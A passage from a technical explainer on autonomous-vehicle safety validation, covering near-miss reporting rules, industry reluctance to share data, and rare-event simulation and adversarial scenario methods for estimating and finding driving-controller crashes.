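Under the present order, companies must report a driverless car that scratches a parked van but, oddly, not one that stops five centimetres short of a child. NHTSA can still investigate events without contact, as it did with the school buses, but it has to hear about them some other way. Companies also don't have to report mileage under the order, so NHTSA can't turn its counts into rates. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the order for no longer requiring companies to report a crash in which a driver-assistance car needed towing, unless the crash also met one of the more serious criteria.

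California requires reports of some events without contact. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), rules adopted on April 28 add hard braking, system failures and immobilised vehicles to what companies report, along with miles travelled. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the duties depend on the permit type and on whether the vehicle needs a driver. Since July 1, police have also been able to send a company a notice when its car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

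The new reports replace California's count of disengagements, which are moments when a car leaves automated mode. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* argues that the old rule produced too many reports of routine events. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. Waymo's figures support this argument, since fewer than one takeover in a thousand led to contact in simulation. But the new wording may leave out a takeover that prevented a collision if the controller misjudged a gap without malfunctioning.

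Hard-braking events are easy to define and verify, but companies can lower the count by making their cars brake more gently, which is an improvement only if the cars also start braking earlier.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires cars to record emergency manoeuvres as well as detected collisions. Manufacturers must report critical incidents to the approval authority, and the regulation's examples include collisions and "potential safety-relevant gaps". The regulation does not impose a general duty to report near misses. UN guidelines for validating automated driving systems of all kinds go further. They define a class of non-critical occurrences that includes emergency manoeuvres to prevent a collision, so under that definition manufacturers' monitoring should include events without contact.

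Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates inspectors to investigate incidents, makes it an offence to withhold certain safety information, and lets ministers require companies to collect and share data. The details, including any duty to report events without contact, depend on later regulations. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full regime running in the second half of 2027.

### Why companies keep the data to themselves

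United Airlines warned its own pilots about the Dulles approach in 1974 but had no accepted way to warn everyone else. Companies that build automated vehicles also largely lack a way to warn each other, partly by choice. Everyone Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed saw benefits in sharing data. One interviewee described cars from many companies repeatedly collecting the same data around the San Francisco Bay Area. No company has a large fleet everywhere, so each could learn from shared data about places and situations it has rarely encountered. Shared records would also help regulators and outside researchers investigate crashes.

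Privacy is the usual public reason for not sharing, but the interviewees considered it manageable, because companies already blur faces and have stronger protections available. They were more worried about what the data would give away:

- what a company treats as dangerous, which shows how it defines safety
- the design of its sensors and models, including prototypes it has not released
- where its controller fails
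- who might be legally to blame, since many rare events involve someone breaking the law

They also regarded the data as expensive to produce, because finding the critical moments in many recordings takes specialised tools and many hours of labour. Several people thought that a well-chosen set of problems was already a large part of the solution, and one called data "the new gold". None of them reported using outside safety-critical data to design vehicles, so most had no experience of what they would gain from exchanging data.

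The researchers interviewed twelve people in 2023, all found through their professional networks, so the sample cannot represent a whole industry. But the reasons the interviewees gave are plausible and suggest why better sharing software has not been enough. Aviation's reporting system protects pilots from punishment, but immunity would not remove a company's fear of helping its competitors.

Some of these worries concern raw recordings more than the lessons drawn from them. Other companies could have tested their own cars for Waymo's school-bus fault if they had known that a car might stop for a bus, treat it as an obstruction, and drive on. That description discloses nothing about sensors or model design. Sandhaus and colleagues similarly suggest a shared virtual platform on which companies could exchange dangerous road scenarios without exposing the models that handle them. The platform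 would still reveal where a company's controller fails, which the company has most reason to hide even though competitors most need to know it for safety. Voluntary schemes will probably be weakest at getting companies to share this information, so the case for a legal duty is strongest here.

### Public collections

Researchers outside the companies have to use whatever data they can find. In *SAVeD*, Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025) searched more than 300,000 social-media videos and kept 2,119 first-person clips of cars with driver-assistance systems. The clips show 1,040 collisions, 602 near misses and 477 errors that a human driver corrected. For the collisions and near misses, annotators recorded details such as the moment of impact, the start of evasive action, the weather, the road type and who appeared to be at fault. The researchers also estimated TTC from the videos, using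 one model to outline objects and another to estimate their distance.

For comparison, they list more than 6,000 NHTSA reports and 821 from California, all of them text reports about crashes. They also list a Waymo release of 4,021 videos, which they classify as near misses. The text reports come from official sources but rarely show how an event developed second by second.

SAVeD has 0.6 near misses for each collision, whereas SHRP 2 had nearly four and the 100-Car study eleven, probably because people post crashes more readily than close calls. SAVeD also counts an event as a near miss only if the car took evasive action, so it leaves out cases in which the car did not detect the danger and someone else got out of the way. Zhai and colleagues fit an extreme-value distribution to the events, but the result can describe risk only among the videos that people posted and the team kept. The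 collection is better suited to finding kinds of failure, or testing whether software recognises them, than to estimating how often they happen. Most of the videos also show a human and a driver-assistance system acting together, which is a different controller from a driverless car.

### Recorded and not acted on

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet approaching Washington's National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board. In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported from existing records that commercial aeroplanes and helicopters in the airspace had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

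The 85 closest cases amount to one every two weeks for more than three years. The larger figure was about 1.6% of the airport's commercial flights, common enough to look like ordinary traffic, but a small team could have examined all 85 of the closest cases. The charts also showed the cause. A helicopter flying at its highest permitted altitude along the east bank could pass only about 75 feet below an aeroplane descending to one of the runways. The Federal Aviation Administration had the data and could have seen the problem without a better trigger or a forecast of the collision rate.

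People may fail to act on a close call because it ended well. Dillon and Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants judged the manager of a spacecraft project that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The manager made the same decisions in every version. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to drive a Mars rover through risky conditions than those who did not. The near misses seemed to make the same odds feel less dangerous.

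An engineer who reviews 500 clips in which the car stopped in time could react in the same way, but the wording of a record can change the reaction. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin later found that people became more cautious when a near miss looked like a disaster that almost happened and less cautious when it looked like one that was avoided. A log entry that reads "cyclist braked, no contact" encourages people to see a disaster avoided. A replay can add what almost happened, for example that the car would have hit the cyclist at 9 metres a second if the cyclist had braked 0.3 seconds later. A team can also decide in advance how many such entries will stop a software release, because a run of good outcomes could later make the limit seem too strict.

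## Estimating rare failures by way of close calls

A log of close calls shows how often a controller gets into danger, but not how often that danger ends in a crash. This is why the log with 10 crashes and 10,000 near misses gave no better estimate of the crash rate than the 10 crashes alone. Engineers can estimate how often close calls end in a crash by rerunning them in a simulator thousands of times with small changes and counting the crashes. They can also make dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than on the road, provided they correct for this afterwards. These methods are called rare-event simulation.

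### Importance sampling

Suppose that at one junction, one oncoming driver in 1,000 speeds up while the tested car is turning left. The controller crashes in 5% of the turns where this happens and in no others, so it crashes in 5 of every 100,000 turns. Ten thousand ordinary simulated turns would include about ten drivers who speed up, and most likely no crash.

Now the engineers make half of the oncoming drivers speed up. Ten thousand turns contain about 5,000 such drivers and 250 crashes. These drivers are 500 times as common in the simulation as on the road, so each crash counts as one five-hundredth of a crash. The weighted total is half a crash in 10,000 turns, or 5 in 100,000, which is the correct rate. The standard error is about 6% of the estimate, and ordinary simulation would need about five million turns to be as precise.

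This is importance sampling. Let $x$ be the conditions of a run, $P(x)$ their probability on the road, $q(x)$ their probability in the simulation, and $C(x)$ equal to 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$p = \mathbb{E}_P[C(x)] = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[C(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The ratio $P(x)/q(x)$ is the likelihood ratio, or weight. The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that gives every possible failure some chance, but its variance can be very large if $q$ is poorly chosen.

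If the conditions fully determine the outcome, the ideal choice is

$$q^*(x) = \frac{C(x)\,P(x)}{p}$$

Every run would then end in failure and have the same weight, $p$, so a single run would give the exact answer. But O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that the formula contains $p$, the number the engineers are trying to find.

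Usually chance also plays a part after the run has started. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, show that the best distribution for choosing starting conditions is then

$$q^*(x) \propto P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability of failing from start $x$. If two starts are equally common on the road, and one always fails while the other fails 1% of the time, the engineers should draw the first ten times as often. Drawing it a hundred times as often would leave so few runs from the other start that each of its failures would carry a very large weight.

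Here $f$ is the failure probability of a state, which also gives the most general definition of a near miss. The ideal sampler therefore spends most of its runs on close calls and failures. But if we knew $f$ for every start, we could average it to get the failure rate without running anything. Practical methods replace $f$ with something easier to obtain, such as a measure of closeness, the failures of weaker controllers, or a rough forecast of whether a crash is possible in the next second.

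### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method learns a sampling distribution from close calls. O'Kelly and colleagues measured closeness by the lowest time to collision (TTC) in each run. Their procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Begin with a model of ordinary traffic that has adjustable settings, such as the typical speeds and starting positions of other cars.
2. Simulate a batch of runs and rank them by lowest TTC.
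3. Keep the closest 1%. In the early batches, few if any of these are failures.
4. Adjust the settings so that runs like these become more likely, weighting each run by its likelihood ratio.
5. Repeat with the new settings. When more than 1% of a batch passes the failure threshold, use that threshold in place of the closest 1%.

The engineers then draw a new set of runs from the best settings they found and compute the weighted failure rate. The method works because even an ordinary batch with no failures nearly always contains some relatively close calls, and these show which way to move the settings.

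O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a two-kilometre stretch of motorway in California with one tested car and five other cars driven by neural networks trained on recorded traffic. The search covered about 500 numbers, including 404 weights of the network that controlled the other cars. It found values that boxed in the tested car and made the cars behind it about 20% faster. The resulting traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as ordinary traffic.

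For the rarest event in one comparison, a TTC below 0.14 seconds, 100,000 runs with the learned settings gave a standard error of 45% of the estimate, against 70% for 100,000 ordinary runs. But learning the settings had already taken 500,000 runs, in 100 batches of 5,000. If those runs are counted, ordinary simulation with the same total would have been more accurate, with an error of about 37%. Learning the settings is worthwhile when the event is rarer or when engineers can reuse them. For a slower, camera-based controller, the team cut the learning to 20,000 runs.

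The measure of closeness also affected which dangers the search favoured. The team calculated TTC from the centre of the tested car. Because a car is narrower than it is long, sideswipes got lower values than front or rear collisions and were therefore common among the most dangerous runs.

The method is simpler with fewer settings to adjust. *Importance Sampling-Guided Meta-Training for Intelligent Agents in Highly Interactive Environments* (Arief, Timmerman and colleagues, 2024) adjusts a single number, the aggressiveness of the other drivers, using the 10% of runs in which the tested car earned the lowest reward. It then weights the failures to estimate the failure rate in normal traffic. A single number is easy to learn, but adjusting it can only find failures that depend on aggressiveness.

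### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a formula for dangerous traffic. It breaks the failure into a series of closer and closer calls, each fairly likely given the one before. If $F_1$ is a mildly close call and $F_6$ is the failure itself, then

$$P(F_6) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_6 \mid F_5)$$

For the left turn, the engineers could start with 1,000 ordinary runs and rank them by minimum clearance. If the closest 100 came within 2 metres, the first level would be 2 metres, and its probability would be 0.1.

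The engineers copy the conditions of those 100 runs until they have 1,000 again. They change each copy slightly, perhaps by making the oncoming car a little faster, and rerun it. If the changed run still comes within 2 metres, it can replace the old one, with a probability that depends on how common its conditions are in ordinary traffic. Otherwise the old run stays. After enough rounds, the 1,000 runs are a sample of ordinary turns that come within 2 metres. The closest 100 of them might come within 1.2 metres, which becomes the second level, and the engineers repeat the process until they reach contact.

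If each of six levels has a probability of 0.1, the failure chance is one in a million. With 1,000 independent runs at each level, the squared relative errors add up:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{1-p_k}{1000\,p_k} = 6 \times \frac{0.9}{100} = 0.054$$

The square root is 0.23, so 6,000 runs estimate a one-in-a-million chance to within about 23%. Plain simulation would need about 18.5 million runs.

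That somewhat overstates the advantage of splitting, because a changed copy resembles its original and each level needs several rounds of changes. With ten rounds at each of the five later levels, the total is 51,000 runs. If the copies remain so similar that 1,000 of them give only as much information as 250 independent runs, the error rises to 43%. Plain simulation would still need about 5.3 million runs to match that error, roughly a hundred times as many.

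The saving grows as failures get rarer. Estimating a chance of one in a billion rather than one in a million takes nine levels instead of six, while plain simulation needs a thousand times as many runs. *SCARCE* (2026), which uses a version called subset simulation, gives the standard rule of setting each level so that a fixed share of runs, typically 10%, reaches the next. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that if the levels are too far apart, each step becomes a rare-event problem of its own. Setting them too close together creates too many levels. The last level must be the actual failure. If the engineers stop at a clearance of 5 centimetres, they have estimated how often the car passes that close, not how often it collides. Because splitting simulates the whole way to contact, it needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, unlike forecasts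 based on extreme value theory.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hard levels with a gradual penalty. A run far from failure stays in the sample but becomes exponentially less likely as the penalty grows. The method also uses the gradient of the safety score, which shows how to change the conditions to bring a run closer to failure. A neural network reshapes the search space so that runs can move through it more easily.

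They compared this with plain simulation and splitting on six problems, giving each method the same number of simulator calls. These are the typical errors as a percentage of the true failure rate, calculated from their reported mean squared errors.

| Problem | Failure rate | Plain simulation | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial test function | 3.6 in a million | 109% | 13% | 7% |
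| Car climbing a hill | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 240 in a million | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing car, controller 1 | about 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, controller 2 | about 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The two racing controllers are a real example of the problem with controllers A and B. Their average scores were almost identical, at 903 and 899, but one was more than twice as likely to have a disastrous run, meaning a score of 150 or less. Plain simulation could not distinguish them at that level. Neural bridge sampling could, though its errors of 35% and 48% are still large.

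Splitting was worse than plain simulation on the hill-climbing car. The car's neural controller had been formally proven to succeed from any starting position in a certain range if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller sometimes failed. The failing starts formed a thin, twisted region, and small random changes to a close call rarely moved along it. On the artificial function, plain simulation also took less computation for events more common than about one in 1,000, so splitting offers little benefit for controllers that fail more often than that.

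### When there is no measure of closeness

Uesato and colleagues used only whether a simulated humanoid robot fell, without a graded score of how close it came to falling. Training the controller took 300,000 episodes, and the fully trained controller fell once in about 110,000. Fitting a sampling distribution to its falls would have taken far more episodes than training it.

The team instead used earlier, weaker versions of the same controller, which fell often. The training records already showed the starting pose and outcome of every episode. The team used these records to train a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting pose and information about the version, such as how far its training had progressed. A starting pose from which weaker versions often fall may well be a close call for the final one.

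The predictions only need to be right relative to one another. If the network predicts failure risks of 10% and 1% for two starts whose true risks are 0.01% and 0.001%, the sampler still draws them in the right proportions. The team searched for a failure by drawing many random starts and running only the one with the highest predicted risk. They estimated the failure rate by accepting each random start with a probability based on the square root of its predicted risk, then weighting the outcomes.

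They tested the method on the humanoid and on a simulated car that had to avoid hitting walls. For the typical humanoid controller, finding one fall took 33 episodes instead of 110,000, and 6 minutes instead of 77 hours. Including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, the method took about a sixtieth of the time. For the car, finding one failure took 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

The savings were smaller for estimating the failure rate, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car. These savings still help in choosing a controller. When the team compared 50 versions of the humanoid by plain simulation, 36 never fell, so the results could not rank those 36. Using the predictor,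 the team chose a version at least three times as reliable as the one chosen by plain simulation.

The method depends on weak and strong versions of a controller failing in similar ways. *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) tried it on an automatic braking controller and found that the predictor's quality varied greatly with the course of training. A controller doesn't improve steadily, and its old failures may be a poor guide to its new ones. Even so, over ten searches the predictor needed an average of 24 episodes to find a failure, while random testing needed 30,298. A statistical model fitted directly to the recorded failures needed 6. The variation seems a good reason to check the predictor, but not to return to random testing.

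### Changing other drivers only at critical moments

In traffic, other drivers make decisions throughout a run, and the weight of the run is the product of the likelihood ratios of all those decisions:

$$W(x) = \prod_{k} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

where $u_k$ is what the other drivers do at step $k$ and $s_k$ is the traffic state. Suppose a 20-second run has ten steps a second, and the simulation alters the drivers a little at every one. The average weight stays at 1, but if the average squared weight is 1.05 per step, it is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, for the whole run. By a common rule of thumb, 17,000 such runs are then worth about as much as one evenly weighted run. If the simulation alters only two steps, the figure is 1.1, and almost nothing is lost.

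Feng, Sun and colleagues built test traffic on this principle in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). The other vehicles nearly always behave as people do in recorded driving, but at critical moments a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

The network learns by reinforcement. It gets a reward of zero for a run without a crash and, after a crash, a penalty that grows with the weights. It therefore scores well by producing crashes with small weights, which keeps the variance of the final estimate low. But this training suffers from the curse of rarity too, since most steps have no bearing on any crash. Feng and colleagues removed the steps at which a rough, cautious forecast showed no possible crash in the next second and joined the remaining steps, hence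 the "dense" in the title. In a preliminary experiment, in which the network had to cause as many crashes as possible, the filter removed 99.3% of steps. The network learned the task with the filter but made no progress without it.

If the reward penalises every crash, the network can also avoid the penalty by never causing the crashes that are hardest to weight properly. If its own behaviour supplies its training data, those crashes disappear from the data and the final estimate comes out too low. Feng and colleagues encountered this problem and fixed it by collecting the training data with a constant rule that gave a 1% chance of a dangerous manoeuvre at each critical moment, whatever the network had learned so far.

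On a simulated 400-metre drive along a two-lane highway, the tested driving model crashed about 1.6 times per ten million ordinary runs. Estimating this rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary runs, enough to see about 30 crashes. The trained traffic gave the same precision in 91,000 runs on average, about 2,100 times fewer. These counts exclude the runs used to train the network. However, the same traffic also tested a second driving model about a thousand times faster without retraining, so builders can reuse the trained network to test many versions.

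The trained traffic caused about 20,000 times as many crashes per run as ordinary traffic. After weighting, the crash rate, crash types and impact speeds matched those from ordinary simulation, as did the distributions of time to collision, distance and post-encroachment time among near misses. The method therefore produces a large set of close calls with a record of how common each should be, and a set of deliberately staged emergencies lacks such a record.

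Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The estimated crash rate settled to within 30% after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million. These numbers are the paper's least trustworthy measure of road safety because the team used simplified models of the other drivers to keep the number of tests manageable. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not measure its ability to detect other vehicles with its own sensors.

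Several of the same researchers later used this approach for the Autoware test that found about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles. To check the traffic model, Liu and colleagues first simulated ordinary human traffic, which produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The test itself took about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing. At Autoware's crash rate, about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would have produced about 30 crashes, so the faster method was hardly necessary here. The laps were still useful for finding faults. One fault caused Autoware to get stuck after moving aside for a car entering a small roundabout, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed it after receiving the report.

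### A search on a commercial truck

Most of these methods were developed on research software, which tends to fail more often than commercial products. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried two search methods on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck, and random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. A simple research planner crashed in 40% of ordinary runs. The commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000 runs, which by the rule of three is still consistent with a crash rate of up to 0.15%.

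Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to choose the position errors. It rewards likely errors and, when a run ends without a collision, subtracts a penalty that increases with the minimum distance, so it can learn from close calls before it has found any collision. After training, it caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. But the collisions all came from much the same pattern of errors, and those errors were far less likely than the ones behind the collisions found by the other method.

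That method, diffusion-based failure sampling, works more like splitting. It generates sequences of position errors, keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to the other vehicle, retrains a generative model on them and repeats. In 300 runs it found nine collisions and ten near misses, defined as a TTC below 1.5 seconds without contact. The errors were about as likely as those in ordinary runs, and the failures were more varied. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid contact. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

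Stress testing cost about 2 cents of computing per collision, compared with 52 cents for the slower method. An engineer who wants one example to debug would probably choose stress testing, but the slower method is better for finding out what kinds of failure exist. Neither 94.6% nor 3.1% estimates how often the truck would fail on the road, because the team did not reweight the collisions to reflect normal conditions. The assumed position errors were also meant as an upper limit on the errors a sensor may make, so even a weighted rate would describe a truck with the worst permitted sensor.

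### How the estimates go wrong

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose that, at the junction where half of the simulated drivers speed up, the controller also crashes once in 100,000 turns with ordinary drivers, which raises the true rate to 6 in 100,000. The simulation includes only 5,000 ordinary drivers, so there is a 95% chance that none of these crashes occur in it and the estimate stays at 5. In most of the remaining cases, one crash occurs, with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to 25. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their predictor. If it underestimates the chance of failure from some starts, the estimated failure rate will often be too low.

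A sampler can miss whole groups of failures. To avoid this, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a diffusion model, a kind of generative model, on failures at a simulated four-way junction to learn the whole distribution of failures instead of collecting individual cases. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling to handle several separate failure regions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) provides error guarantees that hold for a limited number of runs, and maps the failure region so that engineers can check how much of it their samples cover.

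Splitting can miss some kinds of failure, depending on how the levels are chosen. Suppose a controller crashes once in a million turns because it misjudges a gap, and ten times in a million because its camera misses the oncoming car. Levels based on clearance lead to more misjudged gaps, since those get gradually tighter, but a tight gap doesn't make the camera more likely to fail. Six thousand runs have only about a 6% chance of including a camera failure, so most estimates will be about one crash in a million turns when the true rate is eleven. Repeating the whole procedure doesn't help much, because most repeats will give a similarly low estimate.

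Defining levels by how confidently the controller detects the oncoming car might help reach the camera failures, but only if someone thinks to do it. A simpler precaution is to use half the budget for plain simulation. Uesato and colleagues suggest running both methods and using the plain estimate if plain simulation finds several failures. At worst, this doubles the computation.

No sampling method can correct a wrong traffic model. If one real driver in 300 speeds up at the junction, but only one in 1,000 does in the model, the simulation gives a crash rate of 5 in 100,000 when the true rate is 17, and more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Such errors are likely because recordings contain few examples of rare behaviour. Matching the overall crash rate, as Liu and colleagues did, is a good check on a model of human traffic, but it doesn't show that people will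 behave the same way around a driverless car. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the model and reality could make engineers overconfident, and *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes.

People in the industry seem to share this worry. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a large car company, five of whom rated open questions in testing. How to show that a simulation is credible scored 4.2 out of 5, while how to handle an infinite number of possible scenarios scored 3.2.

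Engineers can correct a behaviour's frequency later without running new simulations if they have kept the conditions and outcome of every run. For example, if new recordings show that one driver in 300 speeds up, they can recalculate the weights and get a new crash rate. They cannot do this for a behaviour that the traffic model never produced, because they have no runs to reweight.

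## Generating close calls with adversarial scenarios

Engineers can create dangerous behaviour that their traffic model lacks. In adversarial scenario generation, a program called the attacker changes what other road users do until the tested controller crashes or comes close. Engineers use these scenarios to find faults and to train the controller. Neither use requires estimating a crash rate, so the scenarios don't have to be likely.

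In the left turn with half a second to spare, the oncoming car travels at a steady 15 metres a second. If its driver accelerates by about 1.2 m/s² from the start, it reaches the crossing point just as the turning car is leaving. Any harder acceleration causes a crash unless somebody brakes. An attacker that controlled only the oncoming car's acceleration could find the crash in a few tries.

### How an attacker finds a crash

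Real attackers adjust many more numbers. Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, let theirs choose the steering and acceleration of up to four cars, four times a second for 20 seconds, which makes 640 numbers. It minimises a cost:

$$C = \min_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} d_i(t) \;+\; \lambda\, C_{\text{pile-up}} \;+\; \gamma\, C_{\text{off-road}}$$

where $d_i(t)$ is the distance between the tested car and attacking car $i$. The first term draws the nearest attacking car toward the tested one. The other two keep the attacking cars apart from one another and on the road. As in the cross-entropy method, close calls guide the search toward a crash.

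The attacker uses a simple formula for how cars move to find which changes in steering and acceleration would shorten the distance. The simulator then reruns the scene so that the tested controller can react. With three minutes of computing per scene, this produced a collision in 82.5% of 240 scenes. The best method without gradients reached 68%, and random search reached 67%.

Adversarial training turns the search into a contest between the attacker and the controller. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, write it as

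$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi_\theta, \phi')\big], \qquad \phi' \sim G_\psi(\cdot \mid \phi)$$

Here $\phi$ is an ordinary scene, $G_\psi$ is the attacker with parameters $\psi$, and $\phi'$ is the altered scene. $J$ is the expected total reward of the controller $\pi_\theta$ in $\phi'$. The attacker is trained to minimize $J$ and the controller to maximize it. Solving both problems at once is usually impractical, partly because most simulators don't supply gradients. Developers therefore hold one side fixed while they train the other, or generate a batch of attacks first and then train the controller on them.

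### From finding crashes to training on them

An early system, STRIVE, used recorded traffic to keep its adversarial scenarios plausible. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) started from eight-second scenes recorded on real roads. They trained a traffic model that turns a short list of numbers for each vehicle into a path and estimates how probable that list is. STRIVE searches for lists that make the planner crash, with a penalty for improbable ones. A rule-based planner crashed in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the originals.

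The team then retuned the planner on ordinary and attacked scenes together. Its collision rate in held-out attacked scenes fell from 68.6% to 51.4%, but its rate in ordinary scenes rose from 4.6% to 6.0% because it now drove too aggressively. Adding a second group of settings, which a learned switch turned on in dangerous moments, brought the ordinary rate back to 4.6%, with an attacked rate of 54.3%. Many of the remaining crashes happened because the planner could not change lanes, a limitation that the attacks made obvious and that no retuning could have fixed.

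Hanselmann and colleagues trained a controller to copy a rule-based expert driving through adversarial scenes. The expert had access to the simulator's internal data. The team kept only the scenes that the expert got through without crashing, about 300, and held back a fifth of them for testing.

| Further training on | Collisions, held-out attacked scenes | Collisions, busy junctions | Average share of junction route completed |
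|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 17.5% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary scenes | 57% | 19.5% | 95.7% |
| Attacked scenes | 29% | 6.1% | 91.9% |
| Both | 29% | 8.1% | 94.4% |

The fall in the collision rate from 100% to 29% exaggerates the benefit of training on adversarial scenes. More training on ordinary scenes alone lowered the rate to 57%. The attacking cars also followed fixed paths computed against the old controller, so a small change in driving style was sometimes enough to avoid them. The junction results are better evidence because nobody had tailored that traffic to the controller. Training on both ordinary and adversarial scenes cut collisions there from about 14 of 82 routes to about 7.

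A controller that has learned to survive one batch of attacks has different weaknesses, which the old batch may not reach. Zhang and Li (2023), in *CAT*, therefore kept generating attacks throughout training. Their method takes a recorded scene and looks for a path for another vehicle that makes this product large:

$$P(\text{other vehicle's path}) \times P(\text{controller's path} \mid \text{other vehicle's path}) \times P(\text{collision} \mid \text{both paths})$$

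The first factor favours paths that a driver might realistically take, and the second makes the result depend on the current controller. On held-out scenes, controllers trained this way drove more safely in both recorded and adversarial traffic. Researchers use this method as a baseline for many later systems.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

Nothing prevents an attacker that only maximises collisions from creating crashes the controller cannot avoid. Suppose the tested car is travelling at 15 metres a second with no room to steer, and the attacker puts a stopped car in front of it. The controller can stop in time if the gap is 30 metres, but at 10 metres it crashes whatever it does. Reinforcement learning works by comparing the outcomes of different actions, so if braking, coasting and accelerating all receive a reward of −100, the controller cannot learn which is better.

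The controller can still improve its score by changing what it did earlier. A car travelling at 11.4 metres a second could have stopped within 10 metres. After enough scenes like this, the controller may learn to drive at 11 metres a second everywhere, in case a car suddenly appears. Mei and colleagues object both that inescapable crashes give no useful signal and that they make the controller too cautious. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) adds that an attacker aiming only at collisions can overwhelm the controller and destabilise training.

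Early work already recognized that some attacks cause crashes the tested car cannot avoid. After each successful attack, Rempe and colleagues ran a second search for a path that would have avoided the crash. They found one for 86.8% of the rule-based planner's crashes and discarded the rest. Hits from behind were most often unavoidable, since the driver behind is usually at fault. Hanselmann and colleagues found that the expert could not solve around 20% of scenes.

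The argument about wasted training seems sound, but the evidence for excessive caution is thinner. When Mei and colleagues trained a controller against unrestricted attacks, it completed 75.7% of its route in normal traffic, slightly more than the 73.7% after training on recorded traffic alone. An overcautious controller should have completed less. The planner that Rempe and colleagues retuned erred toward too little caution, even though they had already removed the inescapable scenes, so checking that scenes are solvable doesn't by itself protect ordinary driving.

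### Steering toward danger with a way out

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework*, changed the attackers' reward. On a straight stretch of simulated highway, the attacking cars receive a reward for approaching and obstructing the tested car and a penalty proportional to the impulse of any collision. The attackers and the controller take turns training. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that learners progress on tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone.

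This reward measures how violent a collision is, not whether the tested car could have escaped it. A violent crash may be easier to avoid than a gentle sideswipe. The penalty is also light. If the simulator reports impulse in newton-seconds, the attacker loses 15 points for a bump that changes the speed of a 1,500-kilogram car by one metre a second, but it earns 10 points for each frame in which it obstructs the tested car. Collisions with the strongest attackers became less frequent as the controller trained, but this result covers only those attackers on that road.

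Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, instead estimate whether the best possible driver could stay out of trouble. They define the value of a state $s$ as

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t}\ h(s_t)$$

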